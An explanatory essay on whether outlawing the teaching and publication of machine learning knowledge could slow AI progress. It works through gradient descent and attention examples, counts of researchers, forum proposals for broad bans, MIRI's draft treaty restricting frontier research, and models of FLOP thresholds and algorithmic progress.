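# Whether banning the teaching and publication of machine learning mathematics could slow AI progress

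## What would be restricted, and how AI researchers are trained

Machine learning is the branch of computing that builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules by hand. Nearly all current AI systems are built this way, including chatbots and coding tools. Universities openly teach the mathematics behind these methods, and for decades researchers have openly published most of their improvements. Some people who want to slow AI development propose a law against teaching or publishing the technical knowledge behind machine learning, so that fewer people learn to do the research and fewer improvements spread.

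A *broad ban* would cover machine learning knowledge in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, has proposed a *narrow ban* covering only research, teaching and publication that advance the most capable ("frontier") systems. No government has tried either. Whether either could work depends first on what the knowledge consists of and how many people have it.

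### The mathematics

Machine learning uses four areas of mathematics: linear algebra (arithmetic on lists and grids of numbers), calculus (how fast one quantity changes as another does), probability, and optimisation (finding the values that make some quantity as small or as large as possible). The American Mathematical Society's *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence with Mathematics* (2024) states that "the theoretical bases for AI lie in mathematics" and asks the US Congress for more teaching of these subjects.

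As a toy example, suppose 2 kilograms of apples cost 6 euros, and a program must find the price per kilogram. Its model has one adjustable number, or parameter, $w$, and predicts that $x$ kilograms cost $w \times x$ euros. The program starts with a bad guess, $w = 1$.

- The prediction is $1 \times 2 = 2$ euros, which is 4 too low. Squaring the miss gives an error of 16.
- The derivative of the squared error with respect to $w$ is $2(wx - y)x$, where $y$ is the true cost. Here that comes to $2 \times (2 - 6) \times 2 = -16$. The minus sign means that the error falls as $w$ rises.
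- Gradient descent moves $w$ a small step against the derivative. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is $1 - 0.1 \times (-16) = 2.6$.

The model now predicts 5.2 euros, and the squared error has dropped from 16 to 0.64. A second step raises $w$ to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to the correct value, 3.

Large models differ mainly in scale. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, though the leading companies have stopped reporting theirs. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the derivative for every parameter in one pass, and training then adjusts each parameter using its derivative.

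The step size matters more than it seems to. At 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first step above moves $w$ to 5.8 and raises the squared error to 31.36, which is worse than the starting guess. Anybody can see and fix this mistake when there is one parameter, but with a trillion, researchers choose the step size from small trial runs and from experience. This kind of skill, which people learn through practice and from colleagues more than from papers, is called *tacit knowledge*.

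The other piece of mathematics worth seeing is attention, the operation at the centre of today's language models. Researchers, most of them at Google, published the now standard version in 2017 in a paper titled *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model computes three lists of numbers for every word in a text: a query, a key and a value. The grids $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack these lists for all the words. Multiplying $Q$ by $K^{\top}$ (the grid $K$ turned on its side) gives a score for each pair of words, which is high when one word's query resembles the other's key. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax then turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for that word is the average of all the values, weighted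 by these numbers.

Suppose a word's query scores 4 against one key and 0 against another, and the keys have length 4. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 2 and 0. Softmax raises $e$ (about 2.718) to each of these, which gives 7.39 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. The weights are therefore 0.88 and 0.12, so the output consists mostly of the value paired with the first key. A second-year engineering student has met every operation in that formula. The arrangement was new in 2017, as was the discovery that it worked so well on large amounts of text.

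### Three layers a law could aim at

The apples and the attention formula belong to different layers of knowledge, and new results form a further one.

| Layer | Contents | Who learns it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mathematics | Linear algebra, calculus, probability and optimisation | All science and engineering students | School and the early years of university |
| Machine learning methods | Established techniques, such as backpropagation and attention | Computing students, engineers changing jobs, self-taught programmers | Later undergraduate and master's courses, textbooks, online lectures and code |
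| Frontier findings | New, unpublished or just-published results that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train | Doctoral students and working researchers | University research groups, company laboratories, conferences |

A law against general mathematics would affect every engineering faculty in the country, so a serious ban would target only the other two layers. A broad ban would cover both, while a narrow ban would cover only frontier findings.

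Frontier findings can become coursework over time, as attention has since 2017. A narrow ban would therefore need either a fixed cutoff date or a committee that keeps updating what is restricted. Companies already withhold much of their frontier research for commercial reasons. Stanford HAI's survey covered 95 notable AI models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without their training code and only 4 with training code under an open-source licence.

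University degrees do not follow these layers either. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* reports that of about 136 North American computing departments surveyed in 2025, no more than 21 had a separate in-house AI degree at any given level. Most students learn machine learning in a few courses within a general computing degree, so a law that closed AI degrees would miss them. To reach them, a law would have to regulate what lecturers say in particular courses, including statistics and applied mathematics courses that cover some of the same material.

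### The inputs to AI progress

Better AI systems come from computing power, data, algorithms and people. Engineers measure a training run's computing power in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 processors. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), in runs that can last more than 100 days.

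Algorithms include the arrangement of the model, the training procedure, and the way of choosing and cleaning data. *Algorithmic progress* means the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If a certain test score takes $10^{24}$ FLOP one year, and better algorithms reach it with $10^{23}$ the next, algorithms have progressed tenfold. The pace of progress matters a great deal for proposals to limit the FLOP used in training runs, because a fixed limit allows more capable systems every year. Better methods can also reduce the size of models. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to pruning and careful selection of the training data.

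A ban on teaching and publishing would affect the people who develop AI methods but leave chips and data untouched. A teaching ban would reduce the number of people who can look for better methods, and a publication ban would keep the methods they find from reaching everyone else. How much progress would then slow depends on how far chips or AI systems can replace the missing researchers, which is disputed.

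### From undergraduate to working researcher

AI researchers usually start with a bachelor's degree of about four years in computing, mathematics, physics or engineering. They then take a doctorate, in which they join a research group, work on unsolved problems under a supervisor and publish the results. US universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computing in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. The median time to finish was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 8.3 years from the bachelor's degree, which includes time spent on master's courses and in jobs. The median age at graduation was 30.8.

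At that pace, someone who enters university in the autumn of 2026 finishes a doctorate around 2038. The effect of a teaching ban on the supply of new PhDs would therefore depend heavily on which stage of training it stopped. If it stopped only undergraduate courses, students already past them would keep finishing doctorates for most of a decade, while closing doctoral programmes would cut the supply almost at once.

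A ban might miss some of the training that researchers receive before their doctorates. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, only 37.9% of the 2024 graduates had taken their bachelor's degree in the same broad field as their doctorate. Many came from other subjects with little more than general mathematics, so a ban on machine learning courses for computing undergraduates would not have affected their preparation. Temporary visa holders made up 57.7% of the graduates, so the American supply of researchers already depends on schools and universities abroad.

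People also enter AI research without a doctorate. Among the people in the United States whom Stanford HAI lists as top AI authors and inventors, 42% hold a doctorate, 34% stopped at a master's degree and 12.5% at a bachelor's. Among those listed in India, only 18.5% hold doctorates. The list is broad. It includes 220,520 people in the United States, and covers people who release datasets and models as well as those who write papers, so it may be a poor guide to who makes the largest advances. But the figures do suggest that counting only doctorate holders would understate the size of the research workforce.

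### How many researchers there are

Few people earn doctorates in machine learning each year. In the United States and Canada, 442 new AI doctorate holders took known jobs in companies, universities or government in 2024, 22% more than in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's education chapter. This is a minimum, because it leaves out graduates whose jobs the survey could not trace.

A rougher method gives a higher figure. The Computing Research Association counted 2,198 computing doctorates from 109 departments in 2024–25, with AI and machine learning the most common specialty. In an earlier round of the survey, reported by Inside Higher Ed, AI and machine learning made up 28% of the total. If that share still holds, they account for a little over 600 of the latest doctorates. The survey also misses some departments. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025)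 puts its average response rate in the United States at 73%. For the two countries together, 450 to 800 a year seems a reasonable range.

That range excludes the rest of the world. By Stanford HAI's count, China alone produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 7.3% for the United States.

Far more people now publish AI research. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the number of papers published across five leading conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

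*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divided the credit for each computer science paper equally among its authors and found that nearly all of the growth in papers since 2010 came from more authors rather than more papers per author. Among submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, the number of authors grew slightly faster than the number of papers. A typical paper has several authors, so the conference authors must number in the tens of thousands. Most newcomers to the computer science section of arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before review, had already published elsewhere, so much of the field's growth has come from people trained elsewhere.

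The split between companies and universities depends on the measure. Of the 442 new PhDs in 2024, 288 (65%) went to companies and 145 to universities. Industry's share was 77% in 2022, and nearly all the growth since then has gone to academia. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to universities and 11.5% to industry. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and a university produced one. None of these figures is a count of researchers by employer. The PhD figure comes closest, but it covers only one year's graduates.

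The supply of new AI researchers may soon shrink a little even without a ban. The Computing Research Association reports that in 2025 the number of computer science doctorates reached a record, while the number of new doctoral students fell 15% at the departments it tracks over time. Anyone measuring a ban's effect would have to separate it from that decline.

### Using the methods and improving them

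Most people who learn machine learning never improve its methods. They apply a published technique or a finished model to fraud detection, medical images or customer service. Stanford HAI separates AI literacy, meaning an understanding of what AI is and how to use it, from the technical skill to build AI systems, and finds that literacy has grown faster in most countries. Finding a better method takes much more skill than building a system.

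In 2024, US institutions awarded about 121,000 bachelor's degrees and 95,000 master's degrees, but only about 6,000 doctorates, in subjects that Stanford HAI classes as related to AI software. Those subjects include applied mathematics and much of general computing, so the several hundred AI specialists account for a small part of the doctorates. The code-sharing site GitHub hosts 5.6 million AI projects, while the list of notable models for 2025 has 95 entries, and three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) made 42 of them. That list is hand-picked, but the difference is too large for the selection to explain.

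A broad ban would therefore fall mostly on people who were never going to advance the field. It could still slow research, because the few who do advance it take the same courses and nobody can identify them at nineteen. But the number of students a ban turned away would be a poor measure of the progress it prevented.

History suggests that the group improving AI need not be large. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied how researchers adapted to deep learning, the approach behind today's systems. It covered all 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, then the two leading machine learning conferences, in the ten years before deep learning took off.

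## The case for a broad ban on teaching and publishing

One of the fullest arguments for a broad ban is a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. It appears under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a 29 May 2024 post in which MIRI (2024) explained how it would campaign for a halt to dangerous AI development.

Another reader had asked which policy would gain a lot of time. That reader doubted that a cap on the size of training runs would do it. Algorithms were improving at least as fast as training runs were growing, and researchers mostly develop them in small test runs, which a cap would still allow. The commenter replied with three measures for the United States, Europe and East Asia:

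- Governments would close all the AI labs and return their assets to the shareholders.
- AI researchers and instructors would have to leave their jobs, with compensation for lost earnings.
- It would become illegal to communicate technical knowledge about machine learning, whether in papers, classrooms, private tutoring or informal conversation. Even handing out books and papers that already exist would be an offence.

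The commenter thought the ban would probably delay AI progress by "many decades", and admitted it would sound awful to many readers. The ban covers machine learning methods and frontier findings, but not general mathematics. A lecturer could still teach the chain rule, but not how backpropagation uses it.

Richard Hollerith, a regular commenter on the forum, makes nearly the same argument in *All of RHollerith's Comments + Replies*. He probably also wrote the 2024 comment, though this is unconfirmed. One person who replied to that comment thought the measures were probably poor policy but liked the method of listing whatever would gain a lot of time, including bad options, and then looking for more acceptable ways to get the same result. MIRI's draft agreement restricts much less.

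A few others want bans about as broad. *FrontierMath*, a mathematician's blog post attacking the AI mathematics benchmark of that name, calls for a ban on all academic programmes in machine learning and all commercial AI development, and for the deletion of all machine learning code. The post, last updated in November 2025, treats AI as having no net benefit, so its author wants to end the technology rather than delay it. Closing the programmes would not affect most students of machine learning, because they learn it in general computing degrees.

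### Why supporters think an incomplete ban would be enough

The 2024 commenter agreed with the objection that nobody could stop people from talking about machine learning or passing on old textbooks, but argued that a ban only has to make the world's researchers improve algorithms more slowly.

This reply depends on how much researchers gain from each other. Suppose ten laboratories each find one improvement a year, all different. If they publish, each can build on all ten by the end of the year, but if they keep quiet, each has only its own, and some will waste time rediscovering what others already know. RHollerith therefore regards free communication among thousands of researchers as the main source of danger. He would be "overjoyed" to see the research go underground, because he thinks even many small cells that cannot publish would be much less dangerous than today's research community.

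Part of this slowdown may have already happened, because the leading companies withhold much of their frontier research. A ban would add the most to it where knowledge still spreads freely, through university papers, conversations at conferences, and staff who change employers.

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, suggests that if publishing better AI algorithms were a crime, almost every company would stop doing it, and so would "perhaps 99.9 percent of people". The site presents this figure as a rough judgement. It also predicts a much larger slowdown if the police pursued underground research networks as seriously as they would pursue somebody enriching uranium in a garage. If 0.1% of 50,000 researchers kept publishing, that would be 50 people, and they would be unusually determined.

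In his profile on a site for reading the technology forum Hacker News, Hollerith accepts that some researchers pursue AI for ideological reasons and would continue after a ban. He concludes that governments should act now, while too much work remains for a stubborn minority to finish.

He is much less confident that any of this will happen. In his LessWrong comments, he calls it "very very unlikely" that governments could drive AI research underground, and says he was arguing only that it would be desirable. In the most plausible scenario he could quickly think of, the United States wins a war with China and then presses Beijing to ban teaching and publishing about deep learning, alongside a similar ban in the West.

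### How much research is left to do

Slowing the field makes it safer only if it still has a lot to discover. The 2024 commenter thought that building an AI able to kill everyone was "probably still a very hard research problem". In the profile, Hollerith says he expects dangerous systems to keep learning as a person does, whereas current ones do nearly all their learning before release. He also expects them to be much better than current ones at working towards long-term goals. He sees no need to ban Gemini 2.5 or ChatGPT 5, both models from 2025, and worries instead about designs that are still being planned or that people will start planning in 5 or 10 years.

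If he is wrong, and today's methods would produce dangerous systems given enough chips and data, a ban on knowledge would prevent much less. Companies would still need engineers, electricity and money, but they already have the methods. In an exchange about why AI took off when it did, RHollerith grants that hardware and scale were important but insists that better algorithms were also necessary. He may be right about the past, but that doesn't show that the next step requires them too.

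People who want to slow AI down also disagree with each other about this. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, partly by forcing AI labs to be more transparent. Supporters of a broad ban, by contrast, want less technical knowledge to be shared, because they fear that somebody will discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that it makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then no longer help. People who think that most algorithmic improvements are useful only in very large training runs consider this unlikely and would rather limit the data centres.

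Hollerith wants the labs to stay shut until someone can reliably control an AI more capable than people, which he expects to take at least three or four decades. His evidence is that people have worked on the problem full-time for more than two decades and report that it is very difficult. Slow progress so far is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it is not enough to estimate how many decades a solution will take. The length of the shutdown affects which parts of the ban would be useful.

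### Careers and prestige

The 2024 commenter expected a ban to work mainly by deterring people rather than catching offenders. Tens of thousands of researchers, with tens of billions in funding, now expect praise and reward for making AI more powerful. The commenter argued that if they came to expect criticism and punishment instead, most would stop, and almost no young people would spend years preparing for the work.

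A credible threat of a ban could put some students off starting a computing doctorate before anyone had broken the law. The degree typically takes 5.7 years, and students who start it are counting on their skills still being legal and respected when they finish.

Some people who favour outlawing research on AI more capable than humanity also argue that a ban could deter researchers even if they could physically evade it. Researchers generally want to work on ideas they can publish, and to do something their society considers good or at least neutral. An illegal result cannot go on a CV or win a prize. If the FBI believed it had a mandate to investigate, even an uncertain chance of prosecution might discourage many people.

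Li and colleagues attributed the growth in papers to a larger number of authors. This gives the argument some support, because a field that stopped attracting people would probably stop growing. The number of people entering the field can also change quickly, as the 15% fall in new doctoral students in 2025 suggests.

But praise and publication probably matter less to the many researchers in companies, who are well paid for work that their employers often keep secret. For them, a ban would work mainly by shutting down their employers or making their jobs a crime.

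### Withholding ideas without a law

Some people have proposed holding back knowledge voluntarily. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), Tamsin Leake argued that almost any idea about AI could do harm once it spreads. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on the theory of AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She was mainly asking other alignment researchers to stop publishing.

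She thinks that building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier task. A published insight would therefore speed up their work more than it would speed up alignment research, even if its author meant it for safety. She wanted such ideas to stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers, although she admitted that no infrastructure for this existed.

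Leake also rejected the excuse that an idea is already public. She argued that knowledge spreads by degrees, and saw no reason to help an idea that is 85% of the way out get to 87%. The 2024 commenter's wish to restrict even old textbooks follows the same logic. Other alignment researchers object that she overrates ideas, because the field has far more suggestions than anybody can test, and people ignore most of them until an experiment shows which ones work. If so, keeping quiet about untested ideas would change little, and restricting experimental results would matter more.

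The computer scientist Emanuele Viola raised a different worry in *We could starve AI* (July 2026). Many mathematicians fear that AI will displace them. Viola suggested that they could keep putting new papers online, but in a form that people can read and AI companies cannot easily scrape, much as the Internet Archive lets visitors read a book without easily downloading it. He expected AI to stay useful on existing topics but become much less useful on new lines of research, which would strengthen mathematicians' bargaining position.

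Viola's plan would restrict only training data. Students could still learn machine learning and researchers could still read each other's papers, so the number of people improving AI would stay the same. The plan might make AI systems worse at helping with new mathematics, including the mathematics behind AI research. A general ban on publication would have a similar side effect, because a company could not train its models on other organizations' unpublished papers, though it could still train them on its own internal research.

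### How fast the number of researchers would fall

The 2024 commenter expected the whole package to delay AI progress by decades. A simple model with assumed numbers illustrates how much of that delay could come from stopping new people from entering the field. Nobody has measured how researchers would respond to such a ban.

Let $N_0$ be the number of researchers when the ban begins, and let a fraction $d$ leave each year through retirement or a change of career. If nobody enters, the number left after $t$ years is

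$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-dt}$$

and it halves every $0.693/d$ years. With 5% leaving each year, which corresponds to an average research career of 20 years, the number halves in about 14 years. With 10% leaving, it halves in about 7.

If researchers left at a rate of 5% a year, 78% would still be working after five years. But if the field would have grown by 15% a year without the ban, the number of researchers would have slightly more than doubled by then, so the ban would leave about 37% of the number there would otherwise have been. Growth of 15% is a reasonable guess. Submissions to NeurIPS grew a little faster than that between 2020 and 2025, and the number of new AI doctorate holders taking known jobs in North America grew more slowly between 2022 and 2024.

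This assumes that newcomers stop arriving on the first day. A gentler law might stop new students from starting but let current ones finish. A field that grows by 15% a year while losing 5% of its researchers must take in newcomers equal to 20% of its researchers each year. If students already enrolled kept arriving at that pace for another 5.7 years, the number of researchers would rise by about 74% before it began to fall. It would return to its initial level about 17 years after the law took effect. The real delay would probably be shorter, because many people enter the field with a master's degree or less.

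The table shows the number of researchers as a percentage of the starting number. The last row shows the projected effect of closing the labs, assuming 90% of researchers leave at once.

| Scenario | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, 15% growth a year | 212% | 448% | 817% |
| No newcomers, 5% leave each year | 78% | 61% | 50% |
| No newcomers, 10% leave each year | 61% | 37% | 25% |
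| Current doctoral students finish first, 5% leave each year | 166% | 141% | 115% |
| 90% leave at once, no newcomers, then 5% leave each year | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Those who remain in the field under a ban would keep making progress, so counting researchers is not enough to show how long AI would take to arrive. Suppose that superintelligence requires a fixed number of further researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person working for one year. The next table shows how many years superintelligence would take with a ban, given how many it would take without one, if 5% of researchers leave each year.

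| Years away without a ban | With no newcomers from the first day | If current doctoral students finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 30 | 11 |
| 10 | Never | 17 |

"Never" appears because a shrinking workforce can do only a limited amount of research. If 5% of the existing researchers leave each year, they will each do 20 more years of work on average, and a growing field would do the same total amount in a little over nine years. If the problem needs more research than that, a permanent and complete ban on newcomers would stop it from ever being solved. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on the claim that a hard research problem remains. Hollerith guesses that dangerous designs may be 5 or 10 years off. Such a ban would delay them by about four years if they are 5 years off, and stop them permanently if they are 10 years off.

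Forecasts of superintelligence range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later. Stopping new entrants would help least if superintelligence is close, which is the case that alarms people most. If it were one year away, the ban would delay it by about six weeks. To hold it off for 14 years, roughly until the AI Futures Project's target of 2040, the ban would have to begin when superintelligence was still about six years away, or about nine if current doctoral students were allowed to finish.

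The model probably exaggerates the delay. It leaves out growth in computing power and any research that AI systems do themselves. It also gives every researcher the same productivity, though a small minority probably makes most of the important advances. Progress would slow faster than expected from the head count if those few left the field early, but would hardly slow at first if they stayed.

### What would work quickly

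Closing the labs and paying people to leave would act much faster than a ban on teaching. If 90% of researchers left at once and nobody replaced them, the rest would do less work in their whole careers than an unrestricted field would do in two years, which is too little to reach any of the goals in the second table. If only half obeyed, those who stayed could still do about six years' worth of the unrestricted field's work.

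A ban on publishing and technical conversation could also slow research immediately by making each remaining researcher less productive. If it halved everyone's output, the immediate slowdown would match that from 14 years without newcomers, assuming 5% of researchers left each year. Evidence on whether isolation has that large an effect would have to come from past cases in which researchers in a field were cut off from their contacts. Inside a large company, thousands of colleagues could still build on each other's work unless the government closed the company too.

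The teaching ban would matter more over the three or four decades Hollerith has in mind. If governments closed the labs but not the courses, universities would keep producing people able to restart the work whenever enforcement weakened. With no newcomers and 5% leaving each year, 22% of the original researchers would remain after 30 years and 14% after 40.

Hollerith would lift the ban on frontier research only when a majority of AI experts and researchers agreed that somebody had found a solid way to control advanced AI. But after 30 years without teaching, few people would be able to judge whether anyone had.

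## The case for a narrow ban on frontier research

MIRI's narrow ban would leave most machine learning courses open, so universities would keep producing people who could judge whether anyone had learned to control advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, includes the ban in a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to last until people can build artificial superintelligence (ASI) safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

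The treaty would control AI development mainly by limiting training runs and tracking the chips they need. Countries would prohibit new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 needed. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

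When Scher and colleagues republished the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still conceded that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, presents its text as a starting point that may contain "some foolish mistakes".

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers research that would bring ASI materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

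- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the computing power it needs
- methods for training AI across many scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Half of the list concerns hardware, so the ban would affect chip engineers as well as AI researchers. It could also spread to other fields. The authors worry that a ban on machine learning alone would push researchers towards a new kind of AI that the law did not mention. So they would let the treaty's officials add brain-inspired AI, connectomics (mapping the brain's wiring) or older rule-based AI if any of these seemed likely to lead to ASI.

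A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide which restricted research to classify as *controlled* and which as *banned*. Researchers could continue controlled research, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would have to prevent banned research. In an emergency, the treaty's director-general could move the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

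A narrow ban needs either a cutoff date or a committee, and this one has both. The division is the committee, and the approved list for medium-sized training runs works as a cutoff because MIRI expects it to include methods from before the treaty and exclude later ones.

Article VIII exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, if it does not advance general capabilities. That condition could be hard to apply, because a method for training a tumour detector on a tenth of the usual data may also work for chatbots.

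### What a university could still teach

Paragraph 4 forbids countries to "assist, encourage, or share Banned Research", and lists "teaching" and "publishing" among the ways of doing so, along with funding, hosting and supervising. The authors say they made the list long so that nobody could escape the ban by splitting a project between countries. If a company in one country hired somebody in a second to operate chips in a third, each government would have to stop the part in its own country.

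The paragraph applies only to banned research and places duties on governments. It would affect lecturers through whatever national laws their governments passed to comply.

The ban would not affect general mathematics. Universities could almost certainly keep teaching established machine learning methods, because the first item on the list covers improvements to training methods rather than existing ones. Forbidding lecturers to explain attention would make little sense while inspectors approved training runs that used it. Students could also train their own models using less than $10^{22}$ FLOP.

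Doctoral training would change much more, because doctoral students train on unsolved problems and the treaty restricts research on some of these problems. A professor could not supervise a thesis on a banned topic, such as a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models, and the student could not publish it at NeurIPS. An electrical engineering department might have to close a project on more efficient AI chips. Some students could move to permitted applications and learn many of the same skills, so many people would still be able to restart frontier research if the treaty failed.

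MIRI's draft is less clear about recent discoveries. If a researcher published a result a month before the treaty took effect, a lecturer who taught it afterwards might be sharing banned research or teaching an established method. The draft would leave such questions to the Research Controls division.

### Why MIRI would restrict research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think their treaty would fail without such restrictions. AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms, so if only one were limited, AI could still improve through the other.

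Their first reason is steady algorithmic progress. They cite a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. At that pace, to keep the same control over what people could build, inspectors would have to monitor clusters two-thirds smaller each year, and eventually home computers. The authors doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

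Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 study, the transformer, the design that made attention central to language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Two more jumps of that size would cut a requirement of $10^{24}$ FLOP to about $2 \times 10^{22}$, close to the level that nobody monitors. Officials would have time to tighten the limits if progress were steady, but they might get almost no warning of a jump.

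The third reason is that somebody might build ASI by a different route that needs little computing power, in which case limits on chips would not help. This is the weakest of the three, because the case made for it does not show that any rival to deep learning is close to working. The best evidence offered is that current AI systems need far more data than people do to learn, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist but doesn't show how hard they are to find.

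### How long the limits would last

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes $C_0$ FLOP to train today, and that the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ every year. It will reach a lower level $C_1$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln r}$$

years. Going from $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP is a hundredfold fall. If the requirement drops threefold a year, it will be about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ after one year, $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ after two and $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ after four. It will pass the unmonitored level after 4.2 years. At sixfold a year this takes 2.6 years. If a research ban cut progress to 1.2-fold a year, it would take about 25 years.

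At their full rated speed, 16 H100s would take two years to complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice, but only about a week for a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP.

Officials could respond by lowering the level below which computing is unmonitored, but this would soon affect ordinary users. After five years of threefold annual progress, they would have to lower it from $10^{22}$ to about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to keep the same control. Sixteen H100s can reach that level in 43 minutes, and one H100 can reach it in half a day. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a home computer would need one to five days.

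Nobody knows whether $10^{24}$ FLOP is the right starting limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the limits as two gambles: that nobody can train ASI with $10^{24}$ FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins, and that illegal research afterwards will not make $10^{22}$ FLOP enough. The limits would last longer if ASI needed more computation. The largest training runs have probably exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If ASI would take $10^{27}$ FLOP today, the requirement would fall to the unmonitored level of $10^{22}$ FLOP in 10.5 years if progress reduced it threefold each year, and in 63 years if progress reduced it 1.2-fold each year.

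Some of this margin would be gone by the time the treaty took effect, which MIRI imagined happening one to two years after publication. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve what took $9 \times 10^{24}$ at the start. The ban could not undo those improvements, so negotiators would have to set lower limits.

### How fast algorithms improve

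Published estimates of the rate differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' threefold figure covers the years 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, which later turns the model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason through problems.

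*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. It used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much a score rises with computation when the methods stay the same. On average, multiplying the computation by $e$ added 0.168 points. Better methods added a further 0.297 points a year at the frontier. Matching a year's gain from better methods through computation alone would have required about six times as much computation ($e^{0.297/0.168}$).

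The sixfold figure depends heavily on the 0.168. The estimate is fourfold with the Llama 2 family alone and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, though the researchers distrust the twentyfold result. Their full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of benchmark scores, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less computation than any earlier model. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to some scores was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold.

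The individual lines ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic said this range suggested the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. Removing both models left the median at 16-fold and lowered the average to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the method's estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

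Catching up is faster partly because of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. But no ASI exists to copy, so a secret project trying to build the first one would have to rely on frontier progress, which is probably slower than 16-fold a year. The catch-up rate is a better guide to how soon people with few chips could copy an existing model.

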